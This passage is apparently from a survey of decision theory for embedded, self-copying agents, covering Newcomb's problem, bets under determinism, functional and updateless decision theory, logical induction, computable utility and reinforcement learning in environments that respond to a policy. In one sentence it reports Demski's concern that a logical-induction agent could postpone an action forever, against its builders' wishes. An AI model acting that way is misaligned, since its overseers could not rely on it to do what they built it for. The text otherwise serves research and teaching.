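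Most causalists treat Newcomb's problem like the gene story, in which some earlier factor influences both the decision and the prediction. Spohn suggests that the decision itself may cause both the act and the prediction. If someone was committed to taking one box all along, the predictor can detect that commitment. The decision to take one box then helps cause the $1,000,000 to be there, without any cause coming after its effect.

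Spohn's "reflexive" models give each act a separate node for the decision behind it. A decision covers the agent's whole state of belief, desire and intention, and it can have effects other than the act. To recover an ordinary model, Spohn removes the decision node and draws an arrow from the act to each of the decision's other effects, even those that preceded the act. In Newcomb's problem, the arrow from the act to the prediction represents their common cause in the decision, not backward causation. An agent can then maximize expected utility in the ordinary way and take one box. Correlations from any other source, such as the gene, still do not count.

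Spohn admits that it sounds strange to be committed to an act without having thought about it. This is less strange for a trained program, because its parameters may already settle how it will respond to an input it has never received. Whether his model favours being nice depends on what we call the decision. If the decision is an event inside the first copy while it runs, it does not cause the second copy's act, and the copies are like people who share a gene. If the decision is a commitment present in the program before anyone copied it, it causes both acts, and being nice is better. Spohn's models make this question explicit, but the theorist still has to answer it.

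### Deliberating until the evidence runs out

Another proposal is that an agent's acts stop being evidence once it understands itself well enough, so the two rules agree. Suppose your little finger tickles whenever the predictor has put the $1,000,000 in the box. Once you have checked for the tickle, your choice gives no further evidence about the box, and under the evidential rule you should take both boxes. Ellery Eells argued that knowing your own beliefs and desires can replace the tickle. If whatever the predictor detected affects your choice only through those beliefs and desires, then once you know them, your choice gives no further evidence about the box.

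In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) examines whether deliberation would lead an agent to this point. Skyrms's model of deliberation suggested that it might not. In that model, the agent keeps raising its credence in whichever act looks better. Skyrms assumed that the agent's acts are strong evidence while it is undecided, and stop being evidence as it becomes certain of either one.

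To see what goes wrong, let x be the first copy's probability for being nasty. Suppose the second copy's probability of being nice is 0.5 + 1.6x(1 − x) if the first is nice and 0.5 − 1.6x(1 − x) if the first is nasty. At x = 0.5 these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so being nice looks better and x falls. When x reaches about 0.09, they are 0.64 and 0.36, and both acts are worth about 3.2. The first copy stops there, almost sure that it will be nice but still undecided. It becomes certain to be nasty only if it starts with x above about 0.91.

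Huttegger objects that a rational agent would not stop thinking just because two acts look equally good, as long as its acts still give evidence that further reflection might account for. In his model, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other until they are equal. The agent may lean towards taking one box at first, but it always ends up certain that it will take both.

The evidential rule recommends that the first copy be nasty once the probability of a match falls below 0.64, even if some correlation remains. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's reliability would have to fall below 0.5005 for the rule to recommend taking both boxes, because the $1,000 is so small compared with the $1,000,000.

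Lewis objected that decision theory should also guide agents that do not know their own minds. Huttegger replies that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that any theory can be too demanding for some agents. But he accepts an important exception for agents that believe the predictor knows more about how they make decisions than they could learn by introspection. For them, deliberation may not remove all of the correlation. They think that something other than their beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what they do, so they do not expect to be fully effective as agents. An agent that follows the causal rule can be in the same position, and Huttegger says it may then choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

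An embedded agent could easily be in that position, because other people may have read its code and the agent is too small to contain a complete model of itself. For copies, whether an act is evidence about the other copy depends on why it would ever differ from the act that deliberation favours. If the only reason is that each copy has its own random device, as in the exploration example, a nasty act is no evidence about the other copy, and both rules recommend being nasty. But if the deviation would come from a flaw in the shared program, the other copy probably has the flaw too, and the act remains evidence. Trained programs can share many such flaws that they cannot detect by introspection. For copies of one trained program, Huttegger's exception may therefore be the normal case.

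### Betting on the past

Under the causal rule, the agent holds fixed whatever it can't influence. In a deterministic world this can be impossible. *Decision-making under determinism* points out that we have no causal control over the distant past or the laws of nature, but that together they logically determine what we will do. So we can't hold both fixed and still vary the act.

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed turns this into an argument against the causal rule. His example is Suzie, who believes that earlier events determine her choices but that she is still free to choose. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2.

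| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| **Bet 2** | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 in each column, and Suzie can't change the past, so the causal rule seems to favour Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. In *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*, Ahmed concludes that the causal rule recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose over one she is certain to win, and that this refutes the rule.

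Schwarz replies in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that P may be within Suzie's control. P implies that she takes Bet 2, so she can make P false by taking Bet 1. A causalist can therefore recommend Bet 2. Also, if the bookmaker settles the bets by watching what she does, her winnings depend on her act and not on the past. Ahmed's more precise version avoids these problems by using a proposition about the world 10,000 years ago. Schwarz thinks this version resembles Newcomb's problem, with the distant past in the role of the prediction, and he is inclined to accept the causal advice.

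This version is less far-fetched when the agent is a program, because the bookmaker can run the same code on the same input in advance and set aside the winnings before the program chooses. The payment then does not depend causally on the program's act, and the bet becomes a Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. People who disagree about Newcomb's problem will therefore disagree about this bet.

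Schwarz finds another of Ahmed's cases more troubling. Suppose you have strong evidence for a deterministic theory S of the laws of nature. You affirm S by raising your hand and deny it by lowering your hand, and you want to say what is true. Surely you should affirm S. But the past and S together imply either that you will raise your hand or that you will lower it, and you can't change which of these they imply.

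- If it implies that you will lower your hand, raising it would show that S is false, so you would be affirming a falsehood. Lowering it gives you at least a small chance of being right.
- If it implies that you will raise your hand, lowering it would show that S is false, so you would certainly be right to deny it. Raising it would only probably be right.

Lowering your hand is better in both cases, so the causal rule seems to tell you to deny a theory you have every reason to believe. A program faces the same problem when asked whether a certain text is its source code. The text's output for this question is a mathematical fact that the program can't influence. If the program holds this fact fixed, the same reasoning leads it to answer "no", however strong its evidence that the text is its code.

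Causalists have given several replies. Cian Dorr argues that if you had acted differently in a deterministic world, the distant past would have been different. This gives the right answer about S, but Schwarz objects that on this view an act gets credit for good features of the past that the act did nothing to bring about. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) develops an account on which neither the past nor the laws would have been different. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Boris Kment proposes evaluating each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts the decision does not affect. Under that assumption, taking Bet 2 means that P is true.

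Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, defend a modified rule, Selective Causal Decision Theory. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, agrees that the rule handles Ahmed's cases but doubts that it always recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which was the reason for having a causal theory. Adam Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, argues more generally that no way of supposing an act can both give the right answer in a bet on the laws and recommend taking both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws.

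Schwarz is tempted to say that there is no fact about what you should do in these cases, because the operation of supposing an act is undefined for the propositions involved. This protects the causal rule from giving bad advice, but it would also leave a program that knows a lot about its own code with no advice in some ordinary situations.

### Choosing the output of a program

In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, the first copy supposes that the program it runs outputs "nice" in this situation, not just that it alone is nice, and lets everything that depends on this output vary too. If the 0.9 comes entirely from the shared program, being nice is worth 4.5 and being nasty 1.6, as under the evidential rule. The two rules differ when a correlation has another source. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, having the gene does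 not depend on what your decision procedure outputs, so functional decision theory allows you to smoke.

Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should choose a whole policy using the probabilities it had before it observed anything. An updateless agent therefore pays the $100 in counterfactual mugging, and in the absent-minded driver problem it has no reason to abandon the best policy when it reaches an exit.

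Neither theory came with a representation theorem, and no established theorem does for either what Bolker's does for the evidential rule. Parts of the older results can still be used. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, applies to an updateless agent's ranking of lotteries once someone has worked out which lottery each policy leads to.

Functional decision theory seems to fit Joyce's scheme as a further way of supposing an act, with the program's output in place of the individual act. But the output of a given deterministic program on a given input is a mathematical fact. If the program outputs "nasty", then supposing that it outputs "nice" means supposing something mathematically false. No possible world fits that supposition, and there is no agreed way to say which impossible world is nearest. An agent that has not finished the calculation may still treat both outputs as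 possible, but it then has positive credence in a mathematical falsehood, which the standard laws of probability do not allow.

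## Assumptions all three share: self-reference, computation and complete preferences

All three theorems describe an agent that knows every truth of logic and mathematics, a property called logical omniscience. An agent that needs time to think, such as a program still calculating its own output, does not fit this description.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two reasons for being unsure what a computer will output, even if we know its algorithm. We may not know its input, which could depend on a coin toss we didn't see. Or we may know the input but not have worked out the output, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which we can only learn by calculation.

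The laws of probability rule out the second doubt. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. In classical logic, every statement implies every mathematical truth. So if the digit is even, a coherent agent is as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Suppose someone offers the agent a prize worth 10 if the digit is even and nothing if it is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably value this offer at 5, but none of the frameworks allows it to.

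- For von Neumann and Morgenstern, the offer is a lottery that yields 10 with probability 1 or 0 with probability 1.
- For Savage, the digit is the same in every state, so the offer is a constant act worth 10 or a constant act worth 0.
- For Jeffrey and Bolker, "I take the offer" implies "I get 10" or implies "I get nothing", so it has the same desirability as one of them.

The agent can't even regard the digit as good news. In Bolker's theory, "the digit is even" is either T, the proposition that is always true, or the impossible proposition, which the agent does not rank. Fishburn's *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of the field up to 1980, describes a later version by Jeffrey that gives the impossible proposition the same rank as T. The agent is then indifferent between T and "the digit is even", whatever the digit is.

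A theorist could treat "even" and "odd" as both possible until the agent has done the calculation. Blume and colleagues' approach permits this, since it lets an agent treat equivalent tests as different. But the theorist must then say how the agent's ranking should change as it proves things. The obvious method, which starts with a computable probability distribution and treats each new proof as evidence, can leave the agent's beliefs swinging back and forth forever. Demski and Garrabrant point out that, because of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent using this method therefore has no correct hypothesis to settle on.

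### Finite agents and infinite rankings

An agent smaller than its world can't hold a complete model of that world. Demski and Garrabrant add that such a model would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself.

Bolker's theorem requires an even larger set of propositions. Any infinite algebra contains an infinite list of mutually incompatible propositions A₁, A₂, A₃, .... If the algebra is complete, it also contains a disjunction for every selection from the list, such as "A₁ or A₄ or A₇", and there are uncountably many selections. A program's language has only countably many sentences, so it cannot express most of the propositions the program is supposed to rank. This is a failure of the second grade, because the theorem applies only to an idealized agent that also ranks the propositions the program cannot express.

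According to Fishburn, theories with simple and appealing axioms generally need strong assumptions about how rich the set of options is, while theories that fit the loose structure of real decisions need complicated axioms. Domotor (1978), in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*, accepted complicated axioms so that the algebra could be finite. His conditions are necessary and sufficient for the existence of a probability function and a desirability function that obey Jeffrey's averaging formula. Fishburn finds that the main condition, "projectivity", has little intuitive appeal but makes the mathematical structure clearer.

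Domotor's version therefore still guarantees that a representation exists, but it loses Bolker's strong uniqueness result. In the example of the two program copies, suppose we know the first copy's utilities, that it gives itself an even chance of being nice, and how it ranks the fifteen propositions about the copies' acts. That ranking is the same for any match probability between 7/9 (about 0.78) and 1. To find out that the copy's probability is 0.9, we would need its attitudes to finer propositions, such as ones that also mention coin tosses.

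A careful choice of options can let a finite theory measure more. *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility* presents an earlier theory that has a finite set of alternatives but still measures the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. The theory excludes options whose outcome is certain, on the assumption that an agent's taste for gambling distorts its choices only when one option is risky and the other is not.

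### A proposition about its own probability

Self-reference would limit an agent's model of the world even if the agent had unlimited storage. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the future route of a road whose builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong. Any map that person could draw would be inaccurate. The following proposition creates the same difficulty for an agent's beliefs about itself.

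D: my credence in D is below one half.

Let D be the claim that the agent's credence in D is below one half. If the credence is below one half, D is true, and an agent that knew its credence would be certain of D, so its credence would be 1. If the credence is one half or more, D is false, and an agent that knew its credence would give D a credence of 0. Both cases end in contradiction, so the agent cannot know its own credence in D. For example, an agent with a credence of 0.3 in D gives only 0.3 to the claim that its credence is below one half, even though that claim is true.

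Bolker's theorem still holds in this case. It requires the agent to rank D along with every other possible proposition. An agent with a credence of 0.3 in D can do so without violating averaging, impartiality or continuity, because no axiom links P(D) to the agent's opinion about P(D).

We can no longer infer the agent's beliefs about its own credences from its preferences. Suppose D has probability 0.4 and desirability 3, and "not D" has probability 0.6 and desirability −2. The last two columns of the table redescribe the agent using Bolker's transformation, with a = 1 and c = 0.2.

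| | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | 0.4 | 3 | 0.64 | 1.88 |
| **Not D** | 0.6 | −2 | 0.36 | −3.33 |

Both descriptions give the same preferences, as long as every proposition's original desirability is above −5. But D is true on the first description and false on the second, so if an agent's credence is by definition whatever the theorem assigns, its preferences do not determine whether D is true.

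Many philosophers hold that a rational agent must mostly know what it believes, because otherwise a bookmaker could sell it a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, argues that even an agent grossly ignorant of its own beliefs need not be vulnerable to such bets, as long as it follows a more general version of the usual principle connecting beliefs with beliefs about beliefs. The usual principle requires the agent's credence in A, given that its credence in A is x, to be x. This is too strict for D, which is true if my credence in D is 0.3. Given that I have that credence, my conditional credence in D should be 1, not 0.3.

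An agent can still know its own credences approximately. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves this for logical inductors, reasoners that revise their probabilities day by day. Over time, a logical inductor becomes almost certain whether its current credence in a sentence lies inside a given interval, unless that credence is very close to one end of the interval. The margin for these exceptions shrinks towards zero.

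We can apply this to a version of D for each day, "my credence in this sentence today is below one half". If the credence were clearly below one half, the inductor would assign the sentence a credence near one. If it were clearly above one half, the inductor would assign the sentence a credence near zero. Both cases contradict the assumption, so the credence must approach one half. The inductor can then predict that its credence is close to one half, but not which side of one half it is on.

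An agent that has this kind of self-knowledge may be unable to believe that it does. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* considers a probability function that assigns probability 1 to its own coherence and meets a condition of this sort, called a reflection principle, when we judge it from outside. Such a function must assign probability zero to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies a reflection principle expressed in its own language.

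### An agent that does not know what day it is

The two-envelopes example raised the question of whether "today" can appear in a proposition. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, "today is Monday" doesn't express a proposition, because a single world contains both Monday and Tuesday. An agent with a calendar can replace "today" with a date, but an agent whose memories have been erased can't, and neither can a program that receives the same input twice and keeps no record.

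The usual repair is to build the algebra from pairs of a world and a moment in it, which philosophers call centred worlds. "Today is Monday" is then an ordinary member of the algebra, and Bolker's theorem applies. But the axioms don't determine how to divide a world's probability among its moments.

The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. An agent wakes on Monday and, if a fair coin lands tails, wakes again on Tuesday with its memory of Monday erased. Some philosophers think its credence in heads should still be 1/2 when it wakes. Others think it should be 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings occurs if the coin lands heads.

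Suppose the agent values tails at 3 and heads at 0, however often it wakes. On Sunday, the toss is worth 1.5, so the agent prefers a sure prize worth 1.8. If its credence in heads drops to 1/3 when it wakes, the toss is worth 2 and the agent prefers the toss. Like the absent-minded driver, it has changed its mind without learning anything it did not expect. If its credence stays at 1/2, it still prefers the prize. Each set of preferences satisfies Bolker's axioms on its own, so the theorem does not determine which credence is correct.

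A more drastic response is to keep "today" out of the algebra. One argument for doing so wrongly treats the two awakenings that follow tails as independent, although if one is on Monday the other must be on Tuesday. It starts from the claim that, given tails, each awakening has a probability of 1/2 of being on Monday. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 1/4 chance that neither awakening is on Monday, when one of them certainly is.

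Leaving "today" out still has some appeal if the agent chooses a policy in advance, because it may only need propositions like "I wake on Monday at some point", which have a fixed truth value. But the framework then can't represent the agent's beliefs, when it wakes, about what day it is.

### Computing a utility function

A program could have a definite preference between any two lotteries even if we had no way to calculate its utilities. The classical proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that for each outcome there is a lottery the agent considers equally good, but does not give a procedure for finding that lottery's probabilities. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, proves that such a procedure exists if the agent's preferences are "computable continuous".

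A simple gamble has finitely many outcomes, drawn from a countable list, each with a rational probability. Preferences are computable continuous if they are continuous and, for each simple gamble, one procedure can list everything the agent strictly prefers to it and another can list everything the agent likes strictly less.

Take the agent that is indifferent between Bangkok and a mixture that gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise. A program can run the listing procedures for many such mixtures side by side. It will eventually find that the agent prefers Bangkok to a 0.74 chance of Cardiff and prefers a 0.76 chance to Bangkok, and later it will find the same for 0.749 and 0.751. It can never confirm that the agent is indifferent at 0.75, because a search that has found no preference so far might still find one. But the program can compute the utility of Bangkok as accurately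 as we like.

The resulting utility function is computable, and it is unique except for a computable choice of zero and unit. The proof also shows that an observer who can consult the agent's preferences can compute its utilities. Lopez-Wild gives only a partial converse, which says that a computable continuous utility function yields preferences of the required kind if the set of outcomes is "computably compact". This means that whenever a computable sequence of suitable regions covers the set, a program can find finitely many of them that cover it. Whether the converse holds without this condition is an open question. Lopez-Wild leaves a computable version of Savage's theorem to future work.

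The theorem puts no limit on time or memory, so it is more useful for agents that are programs than for agents with limited resources. Lopez-Wild defends this choice by arguing that limits on what any program can compute are realistic for actual agents but general enough to support philosophical conclusions. Finding an efficient procedure is a further problem.

### The button that may never be pressed

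A computable utility function must be continuous, which excludes some preferences that are easy to state. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski imagines an agent that can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whichever day the agent chooses, and never pressing it is worth −10.

We can write each possible world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for the day the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. A program that calculates a world's utility can search for the 1 and output 10 when it finds it. But if the string contains only zeros, the program searches forever and never outputs the correct utility, −10. No other program can calculate the utility of every world either, because it would have to output −10 after reading finitely many zeros, and a 1 could still follow.

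Demski concludes that utility should be assigned to events rather than complete worlds. An agent that ranks events never has to evaluate an infinite string; it needs only a probability that it will press the button, which it can revise each day. Suppose it gives probability 0.1 to never pressing, 0.45 to pressing on the first day, and half the previous day's probability to each later day. At the start, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After three days without a press, the probability of never pressing has risen to 0.47 and the expected utility has fallen to about 0.6. After five days, the expected utility is about −5.6. These numbers are easy to compute, although the utility function on worlds is not computable. Pressing the button always has utility 10, so an agent with these beliefs would press it immediately.

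The critical review below the essay contains a counterexample. Suppose someone generates a computer program at the start by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and a machine presses the button on day n if and only if the program halts after n steps. Anyone can simulate this process day by day. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. Moving from worlds to events therefore does not guarantee that an agent can compute its expected utilities.

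The reviewer also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and recommends understanding the computable ones first. Demski's stronger point, in the reviewer's opinion, is that an agent's values shouldn't depend on its current theory of physics. If utility is a function of arrangements of particles, an agent that discovers there are no particles has to work out what its utility function now applies to. But the reviewer points out that infra-Bayesian physicalism addresses this problem and keeps the utility function. Roughly, it replaces the usual expected utility with the lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. The reviewer admits that it has a drawback, the "monotonicity principle", which means approximately that an agent can't consider it bad for an additional computation to run.

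In a later comment, Demski admits setting up a false dichotomy to argue at once that beliefs can be about events, that utilities can be too, and that the utility function on worlds then need not be computable. Chaitin's constant is a problem only for the third point. It doesn't affect Bolker's theorem, which does not require anyone to compute the preference ranking.

### Prices for unproved statements

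Demski's preferred position relies more on logical induction than on Bolker's axioms. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.5 means the reasoner will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy is quick to compute can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

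This weakens the older requirement that no set of bets should guarantee the agent a loss. An agent that doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs can't meet that requirement, because someone who has proved more can always find such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the weaker requirement.

- If no quick method predicts the later digits of π, a logical inductor learns to give about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7" for large n. It would similarly value a prize of 10 for an even digit at about 5, as none of the three classic frameworks allows.
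- Given an easily generated list of programs that all halt, it learns to expect each one to halt, often long before anyone could run it to the end.
- If a program never halts but the inductor's axioms can't prove this, the inductor never becomes certain of it. It does stop expecting the program to halt within any length of time that it can compute.
- It has expected values for quantities that mathematics already determines, such as a variable that equals 1 if the twin prime conjecture is true and 0 if it is false.

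The last result gives an embedded agent something like a desirability for facts it has not yet worked out. But the guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how soon they take effect, so the probabilities on any particular day can be bad. The algorithm also wastes computing resources and does not make decisions. The logical induction criterion is not a representation theorem either, because it restricts probabilities directly instead of deriving them from preferences.

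These gaps matter in the button example. Demski notes that if waiting has some benefit, an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing the button forever while believing each day that it will eventually press it. The agent's mistake is coherent, since the theory does not guarantee that beliefs about whether a process ever stops will converge on the truth. Demski regards this as an alignment problem because the people who built such an agent might object strongly to what it does.

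### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Logical induction deals with facts the agent hasn't had time to work out. Two agents trying to predict each other face a different problem. If each runs a copy of the other, each copy has to run a further copy, and neither agent ever finishes.

Reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid this loop. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A standard oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs but not about programs that consult the oracle. A reflective oracle can answer both, because it gives random answers where a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction.

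A program can query the oracle, "Will I output 1 with probability above one half?" and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. The definition allows either answer when the probability is exactly one half, so the oracle's answers are correct.

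According to Demski and Garrabrant, reflective oracles let a theorist describe agents in the same way as the rest of their environment. They also provide a very general way to find beliefs that give positive probability to what the other players in a game will actually do. This removes the obstacle of mutual prediction, but the agents need unlimited processing power and must be logically omniscient, meaning that they know all the consequences of their beliefs. Logical induction drops that last requirement but doesn't tell the agent how to act.

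### Preferences with gaps

The theorems also assume that the agent's preferences are complete. Lopez-Wild mentions two common objections, that maintaining preferences over all possible gambles may demand too much thought and that some options may be impossible to compare. Both apply to an agent with limited memory and several goals. An observer may also fail to find a complete ranking because the agent's preferences conflict. A language model that gives different answers when someone rewords a question may have conflicting preferences, and filling gaps in its preferences would not remove the conflict.

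Jeffrey suggested a weaker requirement, that an agent's preferences be coherently extendible. They may have gaps, provided that some way of filling them would satisfy all the axioms. The agent that prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam and has no view about Cardiff meets this requirement, because Cardiff could go anywhere in the order. But suppose another agent hasn't ranked A against B, which are incompatible, and ranks "A or B" below both. It violates neither transitivity nor averaging, since averaging applies only once A and B are ranked against each other. But any way of filling the gap would violate averaging, because "A or B" would then have to rank between A and B, or level with both.

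Bradley develops this idea for agents that rank propositions. He represents an agent whose preferences have gaps by a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability function and a desirability function. The agent prefers one proposition to another only if every pair ranks the first higher. Blume and colleagues' theorem for incomplete preferences has a similar form, but with programs instead of propositions.

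Suppose the first program copy has no exact credence that the copies will match, but thinks the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.5, being nasty is better, because it is worth 4 and being nice is worth 2.5. At 0.8, being nice is better, because it is worth 4 and being nasty is worth 2.2. The copy therefore has no preference between them. It still prefers "both are nice" to "both are nasty", because "both are nice" has the higher value under every pair.

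Bradley lists ignorance among the causes of such gaps, and argues that the usual theory describes how agents change their minds but not how they make them up. If the copy learns that the probability is at least 0.7, it drops the pairs with lower probabilities. Being nice is now worth at least 3.5 and being nasty at most 2.8, so the gap has closed. The earlier state differed from an even spread over the range, which would have averaged 0.65 and made the copy slightly prefer being nice from the start.

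The pairs in one of Bradley's sets rank some options differently, and these differences represent the agent's lack of an opinion about how those options compare. Bolker's theorem also allows multiple descriptions of an agent, but they all give the same ranking.

### Can a trader exploit the gaps?

The agent with no view about Cardiff looks easy to exploit. It starts with a ticket to Bangkok and swaps it for one to Cardiff, since it doesn't prefer Bangkok to Cardiff. It then swaps Cardiff for Amsterdam, since it doesn't prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam, and ends up with a ticket it likes less than its first. This couldn't happen if the agent were indifferent instead of lacking a view, because an agent that is indifferent between Cardiff and each of the other cities must also be indifferent between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

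But the agent's preferences don't require it to make these swaps. It can adopt a rule of refusing any option worse than one it has given up. It may still swap Bangkok for Cardiff, but it will then refuse Amsterdam. Its choice between Cardiff and Amsterdam now depends on what it held before, which violates the condition that Hammond called consequentialism. Someone who accepts resolute choice will not object to this, and the threat of exploitation alone doesn't show that an agent must have complete preferences.

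However, the rule requires memory, which an embedded agent may lack. A program that keeps no record between calls has only the information that it holds a ticket to Cardiff and is being offered Amsterdam. It could accept a swap only when it prefers the ticket on offer. That protects the Bangkok ticket, but if the program starts with Amsterdam and can reach Bangkok only by way of Cardiff, it will refuse Cardiff and never reach Bangkok.

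The agent can also fill the gaps in its preferences arbitrarily and always act on the completed ranking, for example by placing Cardiff between the other two cities. If its preferences are coherently extendible, this violates no axiom and requires no memory of earlier trades. An observer would then find a complete ranking, and could not tell from the trades which preferences the agent really had and which it had adopted to avoid being exploited.

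## Training an agent in a world that responds to its policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In the standard model, the environment responds to the agent's acts and to nothing else about the agent. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this model dualistic and consider it accurate for a program that plays chess, go or video games. They identify it with Savage's theory. Each act a has a fixed probability distribution Pₐ over observations, and the agent picks the act with the highest

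Σ Pₐ(e)u(e),

where the sum runs over observations e, and u(e) is the utility of e.

We can define a Savage state as a complete list of how the environment would respond to every sequence of actions. The agent does not control which list is true, and each deterministic policy leads to one course of events in each state, so these policies serve as Savage's acts.

This stops working if a predictor has read the agent's code or the environment contains a copy of it, because the response to an act can then depend on the policy that produced it. Everitt and colleagues point out that it is no longer clear what Pₐ should be. Savage's formula fits both the evidential rule, which takes Pₐ to be the probability of e given a, and the causal rule, which takes it to be the probability of e after an intervention that sets a.

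### Learners that estimate the value of acts

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it has picked, so on careful days it has fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. But once self-driving cars are common and known to always drive carefully, other drivers cut in front of them. Careful driving then takes much longer and loses some of its safety benefit. The random trial was misleading because it tested individual careful acts rather than a policy of always driving carefully.

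Bell and colleagues study "value-based" learners in environments that respond to the agent's policy. Such a learner estimates the average reward that follows each act in each situation, updates the estimate as rewards arrive, and increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, while the agent follows it, no available act has a higher average reward than the acts the policy takes.

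Suppose the two copies of the program follow the same policy, which chooses the nice act with probability p, and each copy draws its act independently. A nice act then earns 5p on average, and a nasty act earns 1 + 6p.

| Probability of being nice | Nice acts earn | Nasty acts earn | Average for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| **0.5** | 2.5 | 4 | 3.25 |
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

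Nasty acts earn more in every row, so the only ratifiable policy is to be nasty every time, which has the lowest average reward. The same thing happens in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes always earns 5 more than taking one, but the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, where p is the probability of taking one box.

Their main theorem is that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a strongly ratifiable one. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually almost always picks the act with the highest estimated value, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. The theorem holds because if another act did better under the final policy, the estimates would eventually reflect that and the learner would change its policy. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition if the learner keeps trying every act,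 its learning rates are suitable, and small changes in the policy have only small effects on the environment.

The copies that switched from nice to nasty because of their separate random devices therefore illustrate a general result. The learner ends up choosing the acts that the causal rule selects, even without beliefs about causes, because it compares acts while its policy stays roughly the same.

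A learner that stops exploring has more possible end points. It only has to converge to a weakly ratifiable policy, meaning one under which all the acts it still takes earn the same. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, so the copies could stay nice if they never tried being nasty. But sometimes the best policy isn't even weakly ratifiable. Suppose an agent takes the first of two acts with probability p, and the acts earn 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² and −100(p − 1/2)² respectively. The best policy has p = 0.505 and averages about 0.5. But the first act always earns 1 more than the second, so a learner that keeps exploring can converge only to p = 1, where it earns −24.

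### Learning that never settles

Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy. A learner may still fail to reach it. In "Death in Damascus", an agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to one of them. Avoiding Death is worth 10 and meeting him is worth 0. If the agent goes to Damascus with probability d, so does Death, which makes Damascus worth 10(1 − d) and Aleppo worth 10d. The only ratifiable policy is d = 1/2, which is also the best, with an average payoff of 5.

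One common learner picks the act with the highest estimate, except when it explores, which it does less often over time. It never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge here. Another, the softmax learner, gives each act a probability that rises smoothly with its estimate. A "temperature", which falls during training, controls how strongly it favours the better act. Bell and colleagues tested the softmax learner on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5. Aleppo is then worth 10 − 5x and Damascus 10x, where x is the probability of going to Aleppo, so the ratifiable policy is x = 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

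Bell and colleagues construct another environment, with three acts, and prove that a class of learners that includes softmax almost surely never converges in it. The only ratifiable policy there is to mix the acts evenly, but any learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. In their experiments, agents played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that used the agent's own policy, with a win worth 1 and a loss −10. Learners that mostly chose the act with the highest estimated value went through the three acts in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that the frequencies of these learners' acts never stabilize.

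None of the three theorems can represent the Damascus learner's preferences between acts during training. The learner prefers Aleppo while it mostly goes to Damascus, and Damascus while it mostly goes to Aleppo. Each preference makes sense given the policy at the time, but no single ranking of the two acts can include both.

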